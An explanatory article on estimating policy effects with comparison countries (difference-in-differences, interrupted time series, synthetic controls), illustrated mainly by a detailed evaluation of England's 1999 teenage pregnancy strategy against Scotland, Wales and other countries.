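# Using cross-country comparison to test whether a national AI policy worked

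## Why a change after a policy does not show that the policy caused it

When an outcome improves after a government adopts a policy, it might have improved anyway. Figures from before and after the policy cannot, on their own, show whether the policy was the cause. Researchers also need the *counterfactual*, which is what would have happened in the same country over the same period without the policy. The policy's effect is the difference between the counterfactual and what happened. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, because a country cannot both have a policy and not have it at the same time, so researchers have to estimate it.

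One way to estimate the counterfactual is to look at the records of other countries. The country (or bloc, such as the European Union) that adopted the policy is called the *treated country*, a term from medical trials, and a country without the policy is a *comparison country*. Researchers developed much of the theory while studying traffic laws, tobacco and health insurance. The AI policies that can be studied this way range from a ban on a single chatbot to laws on *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which a small number of companies build. A frontier-AI law typically requires those companies to assess their models for severe risks, to publish and follow a plan for managing them, and to report serious incidents to a public authority. Evaluators would test whether those duties changed anything measurable, such as the number of incidents or the amount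 of safety testing.

### What else could have moved the numbers

In December 1955, Connecticut Governor Abraham Ribicoff announced that anyone convicted of speeding would lose their licence for thirty days on a first offence. Road deaths in the state fell from 324 in 1955 to 284 in 1956, and Ribicoff declared the programme "definitely worthwhile" on the strength of this 12.3 percent drop. *The Connecticut Crackdown on Speeding* (Campbell and Ross, 1968) examined other possible causes of the drop.

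Another possible explanation is a *shared trend*, a change that happens in many countries (here, states) for reasons unrelated to the policy. Traffic deaths per mile driven had been falling for years, presumably because roads and medical care were getting better. Campbell and Ross compared Connecticut with New York, New Jersey, Massachusetts and Rhode Island. All four had fewer traffic deaths per person in 1956 than in 1955, and Rhode Island's rate fell by more than Connecticut's.

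A one-off shock is a single event that affects many places at once, such as a dry winter or a recession. In 1995 a warning about the safety of contraceptive pills went out in Britain, and teenage pregnancy rates in England, Scotland and Wales all rose slightly the following year (Baxter, Dundas and colleagues, 2021, *How effective was England's teenage pregnancy strategy?*). A prevention programme that started in one of the three countries that year would have looked like a failure.

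A change after a policy may also be a return to normal after an unusual year, which statisticians call regression to the mean. Governments tend to act when things are at their worst. Connecticut's 1955 traffic death toll was the highest of the decade so far, and the rise from 1954 to 1955 was more than twice the size of the fall that followed. Campbell (1969), in *Reforms as Experiments*, explained that this happens even without a policy. In any fluctuating series, even pure random error, the point after the highest so far will on average be lower. He advised officials who needed a good result, true or not, to pick the very worst year and the very worst place.

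Finally, another policy may take effect at the same time. In July 1956 Connecticut's state police began using unmarked cars and a great deal of radar, so even a real saving of lives could not be credited to the licence suspensions alone. A change in record-keeping can also mislead. Reported petty theft in Chicago rose sharply after the city's police were reformed, and Campbell attributed the rise to the accompanying changes in record-keeping. Similarly, a frontier-AI law that makes incident reporting compulsory could increase the number of reported incidents even if no more incidents occur.

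Campbell thought that another possible explanation should count against a study only if it is plausible in the particular case. Researchers can often check such an explanation, for instance against weather records. Comparison countries are useful for accounting for shared trends and common shocks, because these affect the comparison countries too. They help much less with an unusual year or a second policy that only the treated country had.

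Data from later years strengthened the case that Connecticut's crackdown had worked. The gap between Connecticut and its neighbours kept widening from 1957 to 1959, while Rhode Island's death rate climbed again. A rebound from one bad year does not plausibly explain the widening gap. Even so, Campbell and Ross found no unequivocal proof that the crackdown had saved lives. A year later Campbell said that it had had some effect, but that Ribicoff's figure of forty lives saved was partly an illusion.

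### Subtracting the comparison country

The simplest way to use a comparison country is *difference-in-differences*, which measures the change in both countries over the same period and subtracts the comparison country's change from that of the country that adopted the policy.

$$\text{estimated effect} = (T_{\text{after}} - T_{\text{before}}) - (C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}})$$

Here $T$ is the outcome in the treated country and $C$ is the outcome in the comparison country. The treated country's outcome before the policy plus the comparison country's change, $T_{\text{before}} + (C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}})$, estimates the counterfactual, which is the outcome the treated country would have had without the policy. Subtracting this estimate from the treated country's actual outcome, $T_{\text{after}}$, gives the formula above.

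Suppose a country passes a law against fraud with cloned voices, and its police count complaints per 100,000 people in the year before and the year after. A second country has no such law. There are two versions of the numbers, both invented.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Version 1: fraud is falling** | | | |
| Treated country | 50 | 40 | −10 |
| Comparison country | 60 | 50 | −10 |
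| Estimated effect | | | 0 |
| **Version 2: fraud is rising** | | | |
| Treated country | 50 | 55 | +5 |
| Comparison country | 60 | 80 | +20 |
| Estimated effect | | | −15 |

In version 1, the minister can accurately announce a 20 percent fall in complaints. But complaints fell by the same ten per 100,000 in the country without the law, so the comparison shows no effect. In version 2, complaints rose after the law, and its opponents will call it useless. But complaints rose by 20 in the comparison country, so without the law we would expect 70 per 100,000. The actual figure was 55, which means the worsening trend hid a benefit of 15 complaints per 100,000. The comparison country's higher initial level of fraud does not matter, because the calculation uses only the changes.

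The expansion of Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes, is a similar example from real data. Some states adopted the expansion in 2014 and others did not, and deaths among adults aged 20 to 64 rose in both groups. *Difference-in-Differences Designs* (Baker, Callaway and colleagues, 2025) compares these rises in two ways. If every county counts equally, deaths rose by 9.3 per 100,000 in the expanding states and 9.1 in the others, which leaves an effect of about 0.1, or practically nothing. If counties are weighted by adult population, the rises were 3.7 and 6.3, and the expansion appears to have prevented 2.6 deaths per 100,000. Baker and colleagues offer these figures for teaching and not as the best estimate of the expansion's effect, and the second estimate is imprecise enough that the true effect could be zero.

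Both ways of counting are reasonable. One gives the effect in the average county, and the other gives the effect for the average adult. Researchers comparing European countries face the same choice when they decide whether Luxembourg should count as much as Germany.

### More years, and blended countries

Comparing only two points in time is unreliable, as Connecticut's bad year showed, so an *interrupted time series* uses many. The researcher fits a trend to the years or months before the policy, extends it forward as the counterfactual, and tests whether the outcome then shifts to a new level or takes on a new slope. *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2016) demonstrates the method with Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which began on 10 January 2005. In 59 months of hospital records, admissions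 for acute coronary events such as heart attacks dropped by 11 percent when the ban began. The paper says researchers must decide beforehand whether to look for a change of level or of slope, because choosing after seeing the data makes it easier to mistake noise for an effect.

The design can account for a steady earlier trend, but it accounts poorly for other events at about the same time, such as the new diagnostic test for heart damage that Italian hospitals had been phasing in since 2000. The effect of a reform that takes hold gradually is also hard to distinguish from background change. Adding a comparison series helps with the problem of other events. *Using natural experiments to evaluate population health and health system interventions* (Craig, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) cites Scotland's minimum price for alcohol, introduced in 2018. Researchers evaluated it by comparing trends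 in Scottish deaths and hospital admissions with those in England, which had no similar policy.

Often no single country is a good match. A *synthetic control* is a weighted average of comparison countries, with the weights chosen so that the average tracks the treated country before the policy. It might be 60 percent of one country, 30 percent of another and 10 percent of a third. The countries the researcher may draw from are called the *donor pool*. Ordinary difference-in-differences with many comparison countries uses the average of all of them. *Splash! Robustifying Donor Pools for Policy Studies* (2023) describes the idea behind the synthetic version, which is that a weighted average of certain countries is a better stand-in.

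Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller (2010), in *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies*, applied the method to California's tobacco control programme of 1988. They estimated that by 2000 Californians were buying about 26 fewer packs of cigarettes per person per year than they would have without the programme. The quality of such an estimate depends on the places combined for comparison, and a researcher should normally leave out those that adopted a similar policy or suffered a shock of their own. Abadie (2021), in *Using Synthetic Controls*, warns that routine applications that ignore the context and the characteristics of the data can produce misleading estimates.

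Even a careful blend will eventually drift away from the treated country, so the researcher needs to know roughly how much drift is normal. A *placebo test* repeats the analysis on countries or dates with no policy, to see how large a gap arises by chance. *Causal Data Fusion for Panel Data without a Pre-Intervention Period* (2024) analyzes each of 30 untreated units in turn as if it had been treated. The gap for the unit that really was treated was much larger than the gaps for the other 30. If many untreated units had shown gaps of the same size, the original result would have been weak evidence of an effect. Researchers can also run the analysis as if the policy had begun some years early, which is called backdating. A gap that opens at the false date is a sign that something other than the law is making the countries diverge.

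### What a comparison has to assume

All designs that use comparison countries depend, in some form, on three conditions: parallel trends, no spillover and no anticipation.

*Parallel trends* is the assumption that outcomes in the treated and comparison countries would have changed equally without the policy. No data can confirm this, because nobody can observe what would have happened in the treated countries without it. Researchers usually check whether the countries' outcomes moved together before the policy. Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022) caution in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* that passing this check does not establish the assumption, and that the tests often have too little statistical power to detect a real divergence. The assumption is also doubtful because governments choose their policies. If a legislature acts because of a temporary spike, the outcome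 would have fallen faster there than in neighbouring countries even without the policy, so comparing countries does not remove the Connecticut problem.

The assumption that the two countries would have changed equally also depends on the unit of measurement. In version 1 of the fraud example, complaints fell by ten in both countries, which implies that the law had no effect. In percentages, however, complaints fell by 20% in the treated country and about 17% in the comparison country, which implies a small effect. The researcher therefore has to specify the unit and ought to have a reason for choosing it.

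*Spillover* is an effect of one country's policy on outcomes in another, which makes the second country a less reliable comparison. It can make the policy's estimated effect too small or too large. Campbell and Ross thought that Connecticut's crackdown might have slowed drivers in neighbouring states too, in which case the comparison would understate its effect. For the opposite case, suppose the law in version 2 drove some fraudsters abroad, where they caused 5 of the comparison country's 20 extra complaints. The background rise was then 15 and the counterfactual was 65, so the law prevented 10 complaints, not the 15 the formula gives. Distant countries are less exposed to spillover, but the nearest ones tend to be the most similar, and it is not obvious which matters more in a given case. *A robust regression approach to synthetic control with interference* (2024) points out that a synthetic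 control has the same problem if the policy has affected countries in the donor pool.

*Anticipation* is a response to a policy before it takes legal effect. Piccininni, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Stensrud (2025), in *Refining the Notion of No Anticipation in Difference-in-Differences Studies*, observe that the standard formal version of the no-anticipation assumption, taken literally, means only that the future cannot affect the past, which nobody doubts. Researchers worry about the effect of the decision or the announcement. For example, there is evidence that insurers in Pennsylvania changed their premiums before the federal government had approved the state's Medicaid expansion.

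In the fraud example, suppose that complaints would have stood at 54 before the law, but news of the bill had already reduced them to 50. The true counterfactual for version 2 is then 74, so the law and its announcement together prevented 19 complaints, but the formula still gives 15. Baker and colleagues would treat the policy as starting at its announcement if the announcement itself changed the outcome. That works for an unexpected decree, but the right date is much less clear for a law that spends years in public drafts.

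Anticipation also makes it harder to check for parallel trends. *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (2026) explains that when two countries' outcomes diverge shortly before a law takes effect, the cause may be early reactions to the law, trends that were never parallel, or both. Using an earlier start date in the analysis may fix the first problem, but the second requires a different comparison country or an explicit allowance for the divergence.

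## England's teenage pregnancy strategy judged on England's own figures

When Tony Blair's government took office in 1997, England had a long record of high teenage pregnancy rates and failed attempts to lower them. The previous government had promised in a 1992 white paper to halve pregnancies among under-16s, but by 1997 the rate was no lower than in 1991. Wallace and Hadley (2026) recount this history in *Joined-up policy making*, written for the Institute for Government, a London think tank. In June 1999 the government published a ten-year Teenage Pregnancy Strategy, which aimed to halve the under-18 conception rate between 1998 and 2010. This rate counts pregnancies that end in a birth or an abortion, but not miscarriages, per 1,000 women aged 15 to 17. The strategy also aimed to get more teenage parents into education, training or work.

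The plan had thirty points under four themes, which *Implementing the United Kingdom's ten-year teenage pregnancy strategy for England (1999-2010)* (Hadley, Ingham and Chandra-Mouli, 2016) describes in detail. The first theme was coordination. A new Teenage Pregnancy Unit in Whitehall oversaw a coordinator in each of about 150 local authorities. The second was prevention, through better sex education and contraceptive services that teenagers would be willing to use. The third was publicity, with advertisements on radio and in teenage magazines, a telephone helpline, and a campaign to help parents talk to their children about sex. The fourth was support for young parents, including childcare and supervised housing.

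The government gave each local authority an annual grant, usually between £300,000 and £400,000, with more for areas with higher pregnancy rates. The usual estimate of the strategy's total cost is £280 million. That may be too low, since 150 grants of £300,000 a year would come to £450 million over ten years.

The UK government ran the strategy for England, which has no government of its own. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland made their own decisions about teenage pregnancy. The main exception was the national media campaigns, which ran across the whole UK.

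### The fall in the national rate

England's under-18 conception rate fell 51 percent between 1998 and 2014, from 46.6 per 1,000 to 22.8. The number of under-18 pregnancies fell from about 41,000 a year to about 21,000.

The strategy reached its target four years late, and opinions of it changed over time. By 2005 the rate had fallen by only 11 percent, and by the time Labour left office in 2010 it had fallen by just over a quarter. In February 2010 the *Daily Mail* and *The Telegraph* reported that the strategy had failed. Three years later the columnist Polly Toynbee called the drop in teenage pregnancies "the success story of our time".

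By then the strategy was over. The new government had closed the Teenage Pregnancy Unit and ended the dedicated grant by 2012, yet the rate kept falling, to 13.0 in 2020. Supporters can attribute this to the habits and local networks that the strategy left behind, but we would also expect the rate to keep falling if the strategy had never been the main cause.

Baxter and colleagues tested whether the strategy coincided with a break in the earlier trend by fitting an interrupted time series to England's annual rates from 1992 to 2016, at first without a comparison country. Before the strategy, the fitted line rose by 0.70 pregnancies per 1,000 each year. From 1999, the slope was lower by 2.22 a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.95 to 3.49. If the earlier trend had continued, England's rate would have reached nearly 60 per 1,000 by 2016, about 40 more than the actual rate of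 18.8.

That effect is implausibly large, and part of it comes from the contraceptive pill scare of 1995. The Office for National Statistics lists several such scares since the 1970s, each coinciding with a rise in conceptions. England's rate rose in 1996 and stayed higher for the next two years. The model had only seven years of data from before the strategy, and these were the last three. A straight line fitted to those seven points slopes upwards even if the rate was flat before and after the jump.

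Baxter and colleagues therefore added a term that allows for a one-time rise in the rate in 1996. With that term, the earlier trend is almost flat, falling by 0.11 a year, and the change of slope in 1999 shrinks from 2.22 to about 1.4 (interval 0.24 to 2.58). By 2016 this adds up to about 25 fewer pregnancies per 1,000 instead of 40. Allowing for a single event removed more than a third of the apparent effect because the estimate depends heavily on a handful of early data points, where researchers usually recommend at least eight.

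The smaller estimate still shows a clear break from England's earlier trend. But anything else that began to reduce teenage pregnancy around 1999, or some years later, would change the slope in the same way. Later causes would affect the estimate because the model fits one straight line to the whole period from 1999 to 2016, while teenage pregnancy fell slowly until about 2007 and then much faster. Some of the change in slope that the model places in 1999 therefore comes from the later, faster fall.

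Changes to the strategy could reasonably explain a delay. The government reviewed it in 2005, gave local authorities more prescriptive guidance, put ministerial pressure on lagging areas, and later found another £33 million for contraception. But the acceleration also roughly coincided with the financial crisis and the first smartphones, and Baxter and colleagues mention research that links the spread of broadband and smartphones to less sexual activity among adolescents. England's national figures cannot show whether the strategy took eight years to work or a new cause took effect in the strategy's eighth year.

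### Local spending and local declines

If the strategy worked, areas that received more money should have seen larger falls in conception rates. *Changes in conceptions in women younger than 18 years* (Wellings, Palmer and colleagues, 2016) provides the best-known evidence in the strategy's favour. It tested whether local authorities that received more money per girl had larger falls, comparing average rates in 148 authorities before the strategy (1994–98) and at its end or just after (2009–13). It calculated money per girl by dividing each authority's total strategy grants over the whole period by its number of girls aged 13 to 17.

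Each additional £100 spent per girl was associated with a fall of 11.4 conceptions per 1,000. Adjusting for region and deprivation reduced this to 8.2, with an interval of 5.8 to 10.5. Wellings and colleagues concluded that the strategy, alongside other social and educational changes, had "probably contributed" to the decline.

The comparison resembles difference-in-differences, with lightly funded areas in the place of comparison countries. The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *Reviewing England's strategy to reduce under-18 conceptions* (2016), the press release for the study, gives the rates for the areas with the most and the least funding:

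| | 1998 | 2013 | Fall per 1,000 | Fall in percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-funded areas | 65 | 31 | 34 | 52 |
| Lowest-funded areas | 36 | 20 | 16 | 44 |

In absolute terms, the rate fell twice as much in the highest-funded areas as in the lowest-funded ones, but the proportional falls were much closer. If the highest-funded areas had matched the 44 percent fall in the lowest-funded ones, their rate in 2013 would have been about 36 per 1,000 rather than the actual 31. Equal proportional declines would therefore account for about 13 of the 18 extra conceptions per 1,000 that the highest-funded areas appear to have avoided, leaving about 5 to explain.

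The right measure depends on what would have happened without the grants. For a decline this large, the proportional measure seems the more natural guess, because a rate of 36 could have fallen by 34 only if teenage pregnancy in that area had almost disappeared.

This matters because the government gave larger grants to areas with higher rates. In an invented example where the money has no effect, district A has a rate of 60 conceptions per 1,000 girls and receives £200 per girl, while district B has a rate of 30 and receives £100. Over the next decade, better schooling or some other cause halves both rates, so A's falls by 30 and B's by 15. A researcher who compares the falls with the grants will wrongly conclude that an extra £100 per girl prevented 15 conceptions per 1,000.

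Wellings and colleagues also analysed percentage falls, which would show no effect in the invented case. Each £100 per girl was still associated with a further 6.2 percent reduction after the same adjustments, though the interval was wide, at 2.3 to 10.2 percent. Equal proportional declines therefore do not explain the whole result.

Regression to the mean might account for some of the remainder, as Wellings and colleagues acknowledge, because an area with an unusually high rate in the mid-1990s would have received a larger grant. The gap between 65 and 36 is far too wide to be the result of a run of bad years, but regression to the mean could explain part of a difference of a few percent.

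Other programmes are probably a bigger problem. The same government was spending heavily in poor areas on early-years centres, on schools, and on payments to teenagers from low-income families who stayed in education. Wallace and Hadley describe these programmes as reinforcing the strategy, which may well be right. The problem for an evaluator is that the areas with the largest teenage pregnancy grants also tended to receive a lot of other help. Adjusting for deprivation only partly solves this, because it compares areas that were about equally poor but does not measure what else the government did for them.

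Comparing areas that had the same starting rate but different grants would address this problem, but there are few such areas because the starting rate largely determined the grant. Wellings and colleagues accept that this makes the effects of the two hard to separate, and they call their finding suggestive, not conclusive.

Comparing local authorities could also understate the strategy's effect. Every area had a coordinator, a grant and the national campaign, so no part of England shows what would have happened without them. If the radio advertisements had prevented thousands of pregnancies evenly across the country, a comparison between local authorities would not detect any of that effect. The factors that explain differences between areas may also not explain change over time. Heap, Berrington and Ingham (2020) found in *Understanding the decline in under-18 conception rates throughout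 England's local authorities* that the characteristics of areas explained the differences between them better than they explained the decline.

### When the money was withdrawn

Another way to test a policy is to see what happens when it stops. From 2008–09 all local authorities could spend their teenage pregnancy grants on other things, and after 2010–11 the separate grant ended. Politicians and charities warned that cuts would put the progress at risk.

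Paton and Wright (2017), in *The Effect of Spending Cuts on Teen Pregnancy*, followed 149 local authorities from 2009 to 2014. They used each authority's reported spending, which is a better measure than the grant it received. Average spending on teenage pregnancy services fell from £29 per girl aged 13 to 17 in 2009 to £8 in 2014. Nearly a third of authorities cut spending by more than 80 percent, while 15 increased it.

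Their basic model extends difference-in-differences to many places and years:

$$Y_{it} = \beta\, E_{it} + \gamma X_{it} + D_t + \mu_i + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here $Y_{it}$ is the conception rate in authority $i$ in year $t$, and $E_{it}$ is its spending per girl. $\mu_i$ removes permanent differences between authorities, so a place with a high rate and a high budget no longer distorts the result. $D_t$ removes changes common to all authorities in a given year. $X_{it}$ stands for other measured influences, such as exam results and youth unemployment, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is the unexplained remainder. $\beta$ then shows whether authorities that cut spending more than average had smaller falls in conception rates than average. If the spending was preventing pregnancies, $\beta$ should be negative.

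A 10 percent cut in spending was associated with about 0.25 percent fewer teenage conceptions. The result was similar when Paton and Wright measured teenage conceptions relative to those of women over 24, to account for general fertility trends. When they allowed each local authority its own underlying trend, the figure dropped to 0.09 percent and was no longer clearly distinguishable from zero.

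The predicted rise in pregnancies did not appear where the cuts to services were deepest. This finding is more useful than the evidence that cuts prevent pregnancies, which is weak. Paton and Wright suggest that cuts could have this effect because easier access to contraception may lead some teenagers to take more sexual risks. But they also call for caution, because the effect is small and authorities may have made the deepest cuts where rates were already falling.

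This is evidence against the idea that local spending was holding the rate down year by year, but weaker evidence against the strategy as a whole. Sensible managers would have cut the least useful projects first, and some benefits would outlast the budget. For example, a nurse trained to fit contraceptive implants can still fit them after the grant ends. Because $D_t$ removes everything that authorities had in common, this study, like the one by Wellings and colleagues, could not detect an effect that the strategy had on all of England at once.

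### The case for the strategy in 2026

Two influential advocates of the strategy, Moira Wallace and Alison Hadley, present it as a model for the current government, which in April 2026 promised to relaunch the framework for preventing teenage pregnancy. Wallace directed the Social Exclusion Unit, the team of officials that designed the strategy, and Hadley headed the Teenage Pregnancy Unit from 2003 to 2012. Those roles give them detailed knowledge of how the strategy worked and also an interest in its reputation.

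The case that the strategy worked rests on the fall in the national rate and on evidence that teenagers' behaviour changed in the ways the strategy intended. In 2002, 40 percent of 15-year-old girls in England said they had had sex, compared with 18 percent in 2018. Among 16- and 17-year-olds at sexual health clinics, the share using long-acting contraception such as implants rose from 10 percent in 2006/07 to 34 percent in 2018/19.

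These figures help explain how pregnancies fell, but they are also before-and-after figures, so each needs its own counterfactual. Over the same years, the share of 15-year-old girls who had been drunk at least twice fell from 55 to 25 percent. Teenagers seem to have become more cautious in several ways at once, and a strategy built around sex education and contraception is an unlikely cause of all of them. The rise in long-acting contraception is closer to what the strategy promoted, but official guidance and incentives for family doctors encouraged these methods for women of all ages, and not only in England.

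Wallace and Hadley acknowledge that it is "not possible to pin down definitively the factors which caused the decline", because many policies began together and much else in teenagers' lives was changing. Hadley and colleagues made a narrower concession in 2016. They said that nobody could estimate how much each part of the strategy had contributed, but they assumed that the strategy as a whole had worked. The 2026 report goes further in its discussion of causes, but then draws eight lessons from the strategy's "success".

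Note 70, on the sentence about causes, contains no evidence or argument of its own. It refers readers to five works for a fuller discussion: the study by Wellings and colleagues, a commentary titled "a hard-won success" that *The Lancet* published with it, the study by Heap and colleagues, and two earlier works by Wallace and by Hadley themselves. The list does not include Paton and Wright's study of the cuts or Baxter and colleagues' comparison of England with other countries.

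## The same strategy judged against other countries

*How successful was the English teenage pregnancy strategy?* (Craig, Dundas and colleagues, 2016) is a sceptical letter to *The Lancet* about the study of local grants that Wellings and colleagues published the same year. It plots under-18 conception rates in England, Scotland and Wales together from 1998 to 2014. The three rates follow much the same path and all turn sharply downwards after 2007, although only England had the Teenage Pregnancy Strategy. Northern Ireland has no comparable figures for conceptions, but births to teenage mothers there turned down just as sharply after 2008.

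Wellings and colleagues had made their own international comparison, which looked much better for the strategy. Between 2004 and 2014, births to under-18s in the UK fell from 13.6 to 6.8 per 1,000, while the average for the 28 countries of the European Union fell from 7.7 to 6.0. But the strategy applied only to England. If rates in Scotland and Wales fell as fast as England's, something common to all of Britain would have to explain the UK's faster fall. The same research team had compared England with Scotland and Wales in an interim evaluation in 2006 and found little difference between them. Craig and colleagues pointed out that the 2016 paper left this comparison out.

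### Subtracting Scotland and Wales

Three of the letter's four authors went on to test the idea properly with Andrew Baxter, then a doctoral student at the University of Glasgow. The rates that Baxter and colleagues report for 1998 and 2016 are enough for a simple difference-in-differences:

| | 1998 | 2016 | Fall per 1,000 | Fall in percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England | 46.6 | 18.8 | 27.8 | 60 |
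| Scotland | 44.7 | 18.9 | 25.8 | 58 |
| Wales | 55.0 | 20.9 | 34.1 | 62 |

England's rate fell by 27.8 pregnancies per 1,000 and Scotland's by 25.8, so with Scotland as the comparison, the strategy appears to have prevented 2.0 pregnancies per 1,000. Wales's rate fell by 34.1, so with Wales as the comparison, the strategy appears to have led to 6.3 more pregnancies per 1,000 than England would have had without it.

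Hardly anyone thinks that sex education and contraceptive clinics caused thousands of extra pregnancies. The odd result comes mostly from measuring the falls in pregnancies per 1,000 rather than in percentages. Wales started from a much higher rate, so it had further to fall. In percentage terms, the falls in the three countries were almost the same. If England's rate had fallen in the same proportion as Scotland's, it would have reached 19.7 in 2016, and if it had fallen in the same proportion as Wales's, it would have reached 17.7. The actual rate was 18.8, so the estimated effect is 0.9 fewer pregnancies per 1,000 when England is compared with Scotland and 1.1 more when it is compared with Wales.

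The percentage scale seems the better choice, for the same reason as with the English districts. A cause that acts on each girl's chance of becoming pregnant, such as a more reliable contraceptive, prevents more pregnancies per 1,000 where the rate starts higher. Using the absolute scale means assuming that England's rate would have fallen by 34.1, as Wales's did, from 46.6 to 12.5, which is far below the rate in any of the three countries in 2016. Still, nobody can prove which scale is right, and a researcher who wanted a particular answer could get it by choosing the scale and the neighbour together.

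The choice of starting year also matters, because 1998 was an unusually bad year for Wales. Baxter's doctoral thesis, *Investigating the fall in teenage pregnancy rates in the UK from 1999* (2021), estimates that England's rate averaged about 6.2 per 1,000 below Wales's from 1992 to 1998, but the gap in 1998 was 8.4. Part of the large Welsh fall was therefore probably a return to normal, like the one in Connecticut. Using the average gap instead of the 1998 gap reduces England's apparent disadvantage against Wales from 6.3 to about 4, and its advantage over Scotland from 2.0 to about 1.

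### Adding a comparison to the time series

Using data from every year avoids this dependence on 1998. Baxter and colleagues added a comparison country to the interrupted time series analysis. With England's figures alone, the analysis had shown the slope falling by 1.41 per 1,000 a year in 1999.

The controlled version fits the same pre-1999 slope to England and the comparison country, because their rates had moved together in the 1990s and seven yearly figures are too few to estimate two separate slopes well. The model then estimates how much the comparison country's level and slope changed in 1999, and applies those changes to England's pre-1999 line to produce the counterfactual.

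In these models Scotland's slope also fell in 1999, by 1.19 a year, and Wales's fell by 1.87. An evaluator who had looked at Scotland alone would have found an encouraging change of slope in the year a strategy began next door. After subtracting the changes in the comparison country, Baxter and colleagues were left with very little:

| Comparison country | Change in England's slope, per 1,000 per year | 95 percent interval |
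|---|---|---|
| None | −1.41 | −2.58 to −0.24 |
| Scotland | −0.08 | −0.74 to 0.59 |
| Wales | +0.14 | −0.48 to 0.76 |

The models show no clear one-off jump in 1999 either. Baxter and colleagues got similar results for under-16s and under-20s, and for a slightly longer run of years comparing Scotland with England and Wales combined. Baxter had hoped to start that longer run in 1987, but he left out the years before 1991 because Scotland's rate was following a different path then. The closeness between the three countries in the 1990s was therefore fairly recent.

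In all three countries the fall was slow at first and then fast, so Baxter also tried a version that allows one further change of slope in 2008. This later change accounted for almost all of the decline. In England's figures alone, the slope fell by 2.17 a year in 2008, while the change in 1999 shrank to 0.08 and was no longer distinguishable from zero. When he added Scotland or Wales and assumed that the 2008 change was the same size in both countries, the model fitted closely and the change was again between 2.1 and 2.4 a year.

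The 2005 review and the ministerial pressure that followed could explain why the rate began to fall faster in England, but not why it turned down at the same time and about as steeply in Scotland, where those ministers had no say over teenage pregnancy policy.

### A blend of fifteen countries

Scotland and Wales are similar to England, but they are also close enough that England's policy may have affected them. Baxter and colleagues therefore also built a synthetic control from a wider donor pool. They began with European and English-speaking rich countries, then dropped four that lacked usable data (Australia, Austria, Canada and Ireland) and eight formerly communist countries because of their turbulent recent history. This left fifteen countries, including Scotland.

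Because few countries publish abortion figures for under-18s, the main analysis uses a less direct outcome than pregnancies, births per 1,000 women aged 15 to 17. It also treats England and Wales as one country, which matters little because England accounts for about 95 percent of the total.

A blend that matched only the average birth rate from 1990 to 1998 tracked England and Wales poorly. Baxter and colleagues therefore tried many ways of dividing those years into groups and kept the one that gave the closest fit. The resulting blend is 67.2 percent Scotland, 29.5 percent Portugal, 1.6 percent the United States and 1.2 percent New Zealand. Before the strategy, the blend typically differed from the true birth rate by only 0.3 per 1,000, when the average rate was 16.2.

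After 1999 the birth rate in England and Wales stayed close to that of the synthetic control. From 1998 to 2013 it fell by 53 percent in England and Wales and by 50 percent in the synthetic control. The typical yearly gap between the two grew only from 0.3 to about 0.4 births per 1,000.

For the placebo test, Baxter and colleagues also built a synthetic control for each of the other 15 countries. They divided the average squared gap after 1999 by the average squared gap before it, so that a country with a poor fit from the start would not look like a success. The ratio for England and Wales was 1.86, and 13 of the 15 countries without the strategy had a larger ratio. Counting England and Wales, 14 of 16 countries had a ratio at least that large, which gives a p-value of 0.88. The smallest possible p-value with 16 countries is about 0.06, far below the 0.88 found here.

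They also backdated the strategy. A false start in 1997 or 1998 hardly changed the results. With a false start in 1995 or 1996, the birth rate in England and Wales rose well above the blend, probably because of the pill scare, which mainly affected the UK.

The synthetic control is less independent of the first analysis than it appears, because two thirds of the blend is Scotland. The main result therefore largely repeats the Scottish comparison, with births in place of pregnancies. Only the versions without Scotland avoid spillover, though Baxter and colleagues write that it should not affect the synthetic control. Portugal is also a problematic comparison because it legalised abortion on request in 2007. That could have reduced births there without reducing pregnancies, and so made births in the blend fall too fast.

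The version without Scotland therefore deserves more attention than a robustness check usually gets. It fitted the 1990s less well, but it showed slightly fewer births in England and Wales than in the blend throughout the strategy period. The gap was small compared with the gaps that arose by chance in other countries. The fading of the pill scare could also explain some of it, because a temporary rise in British rates just before 1999 would make the following years look better against countries without the scare.

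Other versions of the comparison found a gap in the opposite direction. When Baxter and colleagues counted pregnancies among under-20s, the rate fell slightly more in the blend than in England and Wales. They also tried matching countries on national income, education spending, urban population and mobile phone ownership, which meant leaving Scotland out because those figures exist only for the UK as a whole. England and Wales then had slightly higher rates than the blend. A large effect would probably have survived these changes of method, but the gap is small and its direction depends on the details of the analysis.

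### Are Scotland and Wales fair comparisons?

Wales and Scotland also introduced sexual health policies. Wales published a strategy in 2000 that, according to Wallace and Hadley, resembled England's in its broad range of actions, including new guidance on sex education in schools. Scotland followed in 2005 with a ministerial committee, a lead official for sexual health in each local authority, and a target of cutting the under-16 conception rate by a fifth. If these policies worked as well as England's, the comparison would show no difference even though all three had succeeded.

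Craig and colleagues answered this objection by pointing to the strategies' start dates. England's strategy began in 1999, Wales's in 2000, Northern Ireland's in 2002 and Scotland's in 2005. Policies that started up to six years apart should not produce a downturn at nearly the same time everywhere. This seems the best of the replies, though it is stronger evidence that the strategies didn't cause the downturn of 2007 and 2008 than that they had no slower effect.

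Baxter's thesis also cites a trial of SHARE, a sex education programme in Scottish schools in the late 1990s, as a sign that Scottish policy was not reducing pregnancies. The trial estimated 26.4 more pregnancies per 1,000 in the schools with the programme. But the interval runs from 33.3 fewer to 86.2 more, so the trial provides almost no evidence about whether Scottish policy worked.

The objection narrows the question the comparison can answer. Baxter and colleagues acknowledge that they grouped together whatever the other countries were doing as a kind of "treatment-as-usual", and that sustained policy in all of them may have had a common effect. Their study therefore tests whether England's expensive, centrally coordinated strategy achieved more than the ordinary efforts of similar countries, not whether governments can reduce teenage pregnancy at all.

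Spillover is a separate problem, because the strategy's media campaign ran across the whole UK. If the radio advertisements caused the entire effect, all three rates would fall together, and the comparison would show no effect even though the policy had worked everywhere.

Baxter and colleagues reply that people who received the whole strategy should have responded more than people who received only the advertisements. If England did no better than Scotland, either nothing worked or the advertisements worked and the rest of the spending achieved little. In both cases, the result doesn't support copying the whole strategy.

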